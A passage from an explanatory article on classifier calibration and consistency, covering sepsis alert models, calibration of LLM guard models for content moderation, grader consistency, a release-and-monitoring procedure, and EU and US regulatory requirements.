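Errors can also cancel between groups of patients, as in the earlier example of the old and new scanners. If a hospital sends alerts when the predicted risk reaches 35%, it will send none for patients whose predicted risk is 30% but whose true risk is 40%, even if the model looks calibrated overall.

Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. This is reassuring about how well patients are ranked within each group, but AUROC does not measure calibration.

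The labels may be biased. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If doctors order fewer cultures for one group, more of its cases go unrecorded, and the model seems to overestimate that group's risk. Recalibrating to those labels would then lower the group's scores and lead to fewer alerts for its patients.

### How a guard model gets its confidence

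A guard model is a language model that checks the messages going into or out of a chatbot. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. Such a model has no output layer with one logit per class. It writes its verdict as text, so its confidence has to come from the probabilities of the possible words:

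1. The system gives the model its safety policy, the conversation and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe."
2. The model computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
3. The evaluator keeps only the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" and applies softmax to those two.

With logits of 5 for "safe" and 3 for "unsafe," the verdict is "safe" with a confidence of 0.88. This confidence is calculated from those two words alone, so it can be high even when the model fails to follow the instruction to answer with one of them. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 1%, "unsafe" 0.1%, and the rest to other words, the confidence is still 0.91.

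All nine guard models were poorly calibrated. Their average ECE ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 when they judged users' prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 when they judged chatbots' responses. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on one set of prompts and 0.681 on another, which consists of harmful requests.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on Llama2's answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) and 0.494 on Solar's. A company that replaces its chatbot should therefore retest its filter, even if the filter hasn't changed.

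Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, but overconfidence can't fully explain WildGuard's results on jailbreak prompts, where it had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.349. With that F1 score, at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. The remaining 0.21 or more must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence, and lowering confidence further would increase that part of the error.

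### Recalibrating guard models

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on one benchmark and applying it to the others. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. This method divides the probabilities a guard model assigns to a real message by those it assigns to a blank one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Llama-Guard3 gives a blank message a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a real message 85%, the corrected probability is 37%, so the verdict changes to "unsafe."

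The table shows the average ECE for the six models that judge both prompts and responses.

| Guard model | Prompts: uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
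| Aegis-Guard-D | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |

Contextual calibration lowered the ECE on prompts by at most 0.029 and made WildGuard much worse, though Liu and colleagues call it "impressively effective" for prompts. WildGuard rates a blank message 99.5% safe, so the correction labels a prompt unsafe whenever WildGuard rates it less than 99.5% safe. Its ECE fell to 0.001 on the set of harmful requests but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on a more mixed set. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, by at most 0.033. A temperature fitted to a company's own traffic might do better, since the one in this test came from a different benchmark.

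### Verdicts that change with wording or repetition

Guard models' predictions can also change in response to input that should not matter. Liu and colleagues replaced a blank prompt with the single word "unsafe," which asks for nothing harmful. The probability of "safe" fell in all six models, and the verdict changed in two. Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%.

They then tested whether the Llama-Guard models classify a response by its own content. When the response was blank, the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after harmless prompts and 16% to 29% after harmful ones. The models were wrongly basing part of their classification on the prompt.

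Wording and format also affect language models in other tasks. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 science questions in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, varied by 26 percentage points, mostly because of the number of examples. The accuracy of a similar model varied by 8 points, and wording mattered most. An evaluator who tests a filter with only one instruction therefore may not learn how it behaves with others.

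Repeated runs of a model on the same input usually agree, but not always. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a language model graded the exams of 15 students twice, a week apart, and gave the same mark on 96% of the multiple-choice items. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), five gradings of the same oral exam stayed within 5 points of each other for 44 of 50 exams and varied by 6 to 12 points for the other six. The larger differences arose when a half-point change on one answer pushed the average into another band. Similarly, a small change in score can reverse the decision of a filter with a fixed threshold when a message scores near that threshold.

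Some of this variation is avoidable. If a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and the system draws the verdict at random from the probabilities, two runs disagree 48% of the time. Comparing the 0.6 with a threshold instead removes that source of variation.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss inconsistency in a model's answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family.

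A single-try score can't distinguish errors a model makes every time from errors it makes occasionally. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions and a model that fails every question 3% of the time both score 97%. Over four tries, the first model still answers 97% of the questions correctly every time, but the second does so for only 89%.

The 86% is a reason to include repeats and rewordings when testing a guard model, but it does not estimate how often the model's verdicts would hold up. The benchmark tests question answering, not moderation, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once.

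### A procedure for release and monitoring

Hospitals and companies can combine the measures in the following order. Each step misses some failures, and later steps catch only some of those.

1. Collect labeled cases from the place where the classifier will work. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, 1,000 patients include about 22 cases. If the model catches 60% of cases in the long run, chance alone could put the measured figure anywhere from 40% to 80%. The sample also can't contain kinds of cases that have not occurred yet.

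2. Measure accuracy, calibration and consistency for each subgroup. Small groups limit this step even in large datasets. MetroHealth's data covered about a year and 103,818 visits, but only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. Groups that nobody recorded, such as patients scanned on one particular machine, stay invisible.

3. Recalibrate on part of the labeled data and test on the rest. When the classes are more or less common than in training, Platt scaling is a better choice than temperature scaling. A good calibration score afterwards can't show whether the labels were right.

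4. Set the threshold for handing cases to a person, using the costs of errors and reviews as described earlier and the number of cases the staff can handle. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an alert designed to catch 80% of cases caught 76% in live use. Wrong answers with high confidence never reach a reviewer.

5. Count negative flips before every update by running the old and new versions on the same labeled cases. If none of 300 cases flips from right to wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is 10,000 messages a day for a filter that checks a million. Wong and colleagues note that silently testing both sepsis models before the switch wasn't feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

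6. Watch signals that need no labels, such as the number of alerts, the average confidence, anomaly scores and the share of verdicts that change after a harmless rewording. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. A rise in alerts could mean that the model is failing or that more patients are seriously ill. These signals also miss a change in the correct labels when the inputs look the same as before.

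7. Send a random sample of cases to people for labels, including cases the classifier decided alone. If moderators look only at flagged messages, they find false alarms but never a missed threat. Rare misses are still hard to find. If one in 1,000 approved messages is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. In medicine, the alerts can also affect the labels, since an alert may prompt the very tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis.

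8. Recalibrate if the classifier still ranks cases well and only its confidence has drifted. Withdraw it if the ranking has failed or if people can't handle the alerts, and have a fallback ready. Recalibration relies on labels from the recent past, so it comes too late for the cases that revealed the problem and may not fit the next change.

### What European law asks

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and policing, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle." Developers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with a backup plan, and protect it against adversarial inputs.

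Article 15 does not mention calibration, so developers may report a calibration error among their metrics but don't have to. The article requires consistent performance over time, not consistent labels for individual cases. An update that introduces errors in 5% of cases and corrects errors in another 5% leaves accuracy unchanged, so it could comply with the article even though 10% of cases get a different result.

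These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, which would probably include a sepsis model sold as a medical device. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could give vendors a reason to leave old models unchanged. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

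High-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring after release. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this duty remains, but that the Commission will publish guidance and a template by September 2, 2027 instead of binding rules on the plan's contents.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not meant for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards, which should demonstrably reduce the risk, but it sets no standard for a filter's calibration or consistency.

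### What US guidance asks

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. Its most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft with nonbinding recommendations. According to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after release for problems such as drift. These recommendations cover much of the procedure above, but they don't oblige anyone to measure calibration or count flips. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda.

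According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA published final, nonbinding recommendations in August 2025 on what to include in plans that describe future changes to an AI device. With such a plan, a manufacturer can make the described changes to an approved device without a new application, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changed device, and one of these could be a limit on negative flips.

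Some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the conditions for this exemption. One condition is that the software does not analyze medical images, so a classifier of skin photographs or retinal scans does not qualify.
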